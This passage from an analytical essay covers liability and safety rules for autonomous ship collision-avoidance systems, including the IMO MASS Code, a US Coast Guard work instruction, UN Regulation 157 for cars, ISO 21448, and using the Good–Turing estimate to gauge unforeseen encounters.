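Making the developer pay puts the cost on the company best able to correct the controller. But the EU's new directive doesn't help the owner of a damaged merchant ship. American maritime law allows product liability claims between businesses, but in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) the US Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot use them to recover for damage that a product does only to itself. A shipowner who bought a ship with the controller already installed might therefore have to rely on the contract, which may limit the developer's liability.

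A developer may also be too small to pay for a serious collision, whereas shipowners usually carry liability insurance. It seems sensible for the victim to claim from the shipowner and for the owner to recover from the developer. This holds the developer responsible only indirectly, but the victim does not have to find out which of several suppliers made the mistake. It works only if the owner is liable, which currently requires fault or one of the reforms above.

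### The MASS Code

Until legislators decide who pays for collisions, safety rules influence what counts as careful design. The IMO's International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, is the most important new text for ships. National Law Review dates its adoption to 22 May 2026, although IMO (2026) announced it on 21 May. It took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July 2026.

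The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The text covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and excludes warships. The resolution invites governments to apply the text "as far as practicable" to ships of less than 500 gross tons. The text doesn't cover passenger ferries such as milliAmpere 2. The small survey craft in the Lake Erie and wind-farm collisions would come under it only through that invitation, if at all.

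A company seeking approval has to assess the risks of each autonomous function and define the ship's operational envelope. The envelope includes the area, weather and traffic in which the ship can operate safely, along with "all reasonably foreseeable degraded states". The Code suggests limits such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Systems should be able to detect when they are outside the conditions they were designed for.

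Like the earlier draft, the Code provides for a predefined fallback state when the ship is outside its envelope. More than one fallback may be necessary, and none should create an intolerable risk. The company should also have contingency plans in case the fallback fails.

Under the Code, a human master remains responsible at all times. The master may be ashore if nobody is on board, but must be able to intervene and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take over. The masters in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed about three minutes on average for an emergency takeover, so a warning 20 seconds before a collision would hardly meet this standard. The Code leaves the number of ships one person may supervise to the approval process.

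Naming a responsible master also makes it easier to find fault under the 1910 Convention, because a claimant can ask what the master should have noticed. But a master whose warning came too late or not at all was not careless, and a court that blamed him anyway would be holding him responsible for the software's failure.

### Situations that nobody listed

Much of the Code depends on what the company anticipates. Safeguards against several systems failing together should address "foreseeable events" within the envelope, and fallback states are for failures or conditions "identified at the design stage". A company can meet these provisions conscientiously and still not foresee the encounter in which its controller fails.

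Under the Code, the risk assessment should cover systemic hazards, and systemic failures include unforeseen interactions between parts of a system. The test plan should consider "incorrect and unexpected inputs", as well as unusual sequences and timing. These provisions could justify an automated search for failures, but the Code doesn't require one or specify how much searching is enough. It also states that simulation should not replace full-scale testing. Full-scale testing is a good way to find physical problems such as a slow thruster, but it does little to find rare encounters.

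The fallback provisions can also work without a list of possible causes. If the envelope limits how far the ship may stray from its planned track, the ship should enter its fallback when it exceeds that limit, whether the cause is an unknown current, a faulty sensor or something nobody anticipated. The company only has to choose a measurement that can detect the problem early enough.

This doesn't help when a controller fails inside its envelope. If the approved envelope for Meyer and colleagues' ship had set a minimum channel width and a maximum number of nearby vessels, Froan could have satisfied both limits, because land and traffic caused trouble only together. No alarm would have sounded until the ship was already lost. A limit on the combination would work better, such as a minimum amount of free water for a detour around the nearest vessel, but someone first has to suspect that the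 combination matters.

For anything else, the Code relies on the master. It requires an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the controller. The override is a safeguard if the master is watching and understands what is happening, but a master supervising several ships may depend on alarms from the same system that has misjudged the situation.

The Code may affect court cases even while it is voluntary, because a judge can treat it as evidence of what careful companies do. Companies that follow it also produce documents that claimants can use, such as risk assessments. Ships should keep, for at least 30 days, enough data to reconstruct their automated decisions. Claimants under the 1910 Convention generally have two years to sue, so an owner who did not recognize a near miss or a minor contact as important could erase the evidence before a claim is brought.

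### From voluntary to binding rules

IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the committee's next meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026, so the committee had made no further decisions by early December. In *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, MarineLink expects the committee to re-establish a working group to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies try out the Code and report what happens. Work on a binding code is due to start in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

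That schedule gives the IMO time to collect evidence about failures nobody listed, if companies report encounters, takeovers and near misses as well as voyages and collisions.

Without waiting for the binding version, the US Coast Guard issued a work instruction on unmanned, autonomous and remote-controlled vessels on 1 June 2026. According to National Law Review, operators of unmanned systems should notify the Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for safety in the port, before they begin. They should be ready to discuss their sensors, control modes, emergency procedures and operator training, and should have a statement of how they will comply with the COLREGs, especially on lookout, manoeuvring and lights. For vessels subject to inspection, officials may not set crew numbers below the statutory minimum.

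The instruction does not put the MASS Code into effect. It should help with the uncoordinated operations near West Coast ports, because officials can warn other traffic or refuse a bad location. A compliance statement is weaker evidence about a learned controller. A statement for Müller and colleagues' baseline could have said truthfully that the controller was trained to give way, although it did so in only 36 percent of the hard encounters. In October 2026, four months after the instruction, the NTSB still saw a need for national standards.

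### More exact duties on the road

Some rules for cars define more precisely what a designer must anticipate. United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation defines parts of that duty numerically.

If a slower car cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid it when

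t > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where t is the time in seconds until they would collide, v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, t has to exceed 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 11.8 metres. The car covers 3.5 metres of that gap before the brakes act and 8.3 metres while braking.

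The regulation's guidance also models an attentive human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. If that driver could have avoided the collision, it counts as preventable. This gives developers a standard that doesn't depend on how their software classifies the other road user. Uber's system in Tempe repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, but a test based on her position and speed would have stayed the same.

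A similar rule for ships could use a model officer. This officer might need 60 seconds to notice that an oncoming ship has turned the wrong way and to order a response, and the ship might need another 90 seconds to get clear. The controller would then have to avoid any collision in which the wrong turn came at least 150 seconds before impact. Ships closing at 30 knots cover 1.25 nautical miles in that time. I made up both times, and real values would depend on the ship. Such a rule would require developers to prepare for other ships' mistakes, which much of the simulated traffic leaves out.

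The method suits motorways because most encounters there belong to a few types. At sea, two ships may manoeuvre in response to each other for several minutes, and a third vessel may limit what either can do. A human benchmark also excuses a controller in any situation where the model officer would have failed, even if better sensors would have prevented the collision. The general duty still contains the word "foreseeable", so lawyers can argue about how broadly to describe the collision, as they do in negligence cases.

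ISO 21448, a voluntary standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with situations that nobody has listed. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when software works as designed but misjudges an unusual object. Developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They correct the known hazards and test and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The MASS Code has no equivalent aim of reducing unknown hazards.

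An obvious objection is that nobody can measure a set of unknown situations. Statisticians can estimate part of it, however. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is

N₁/n

where n is the number of encounters so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. In the earlier example of 1,000 unusual kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, a set of 5,000 encounters would contain about 303 kinds that appear exactly once. The estimate is 303/5,000, or about 6 percent, which matches the true chance of meeting a missing kind. The developer doesn't need to know that there are 1,000 kinds, or what the missing ones are.

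The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future traffic will resemble past traffic, so data from a calm summer would still make it too low for the winter. Someone also has to decide what counts as a new kind of encounter, and a developer could lower the figure by using broad categories. The estimate measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. Even so, a regulator could ask for it before approving an operational envelope and require more data or closer supervision in waters where the figure is high.
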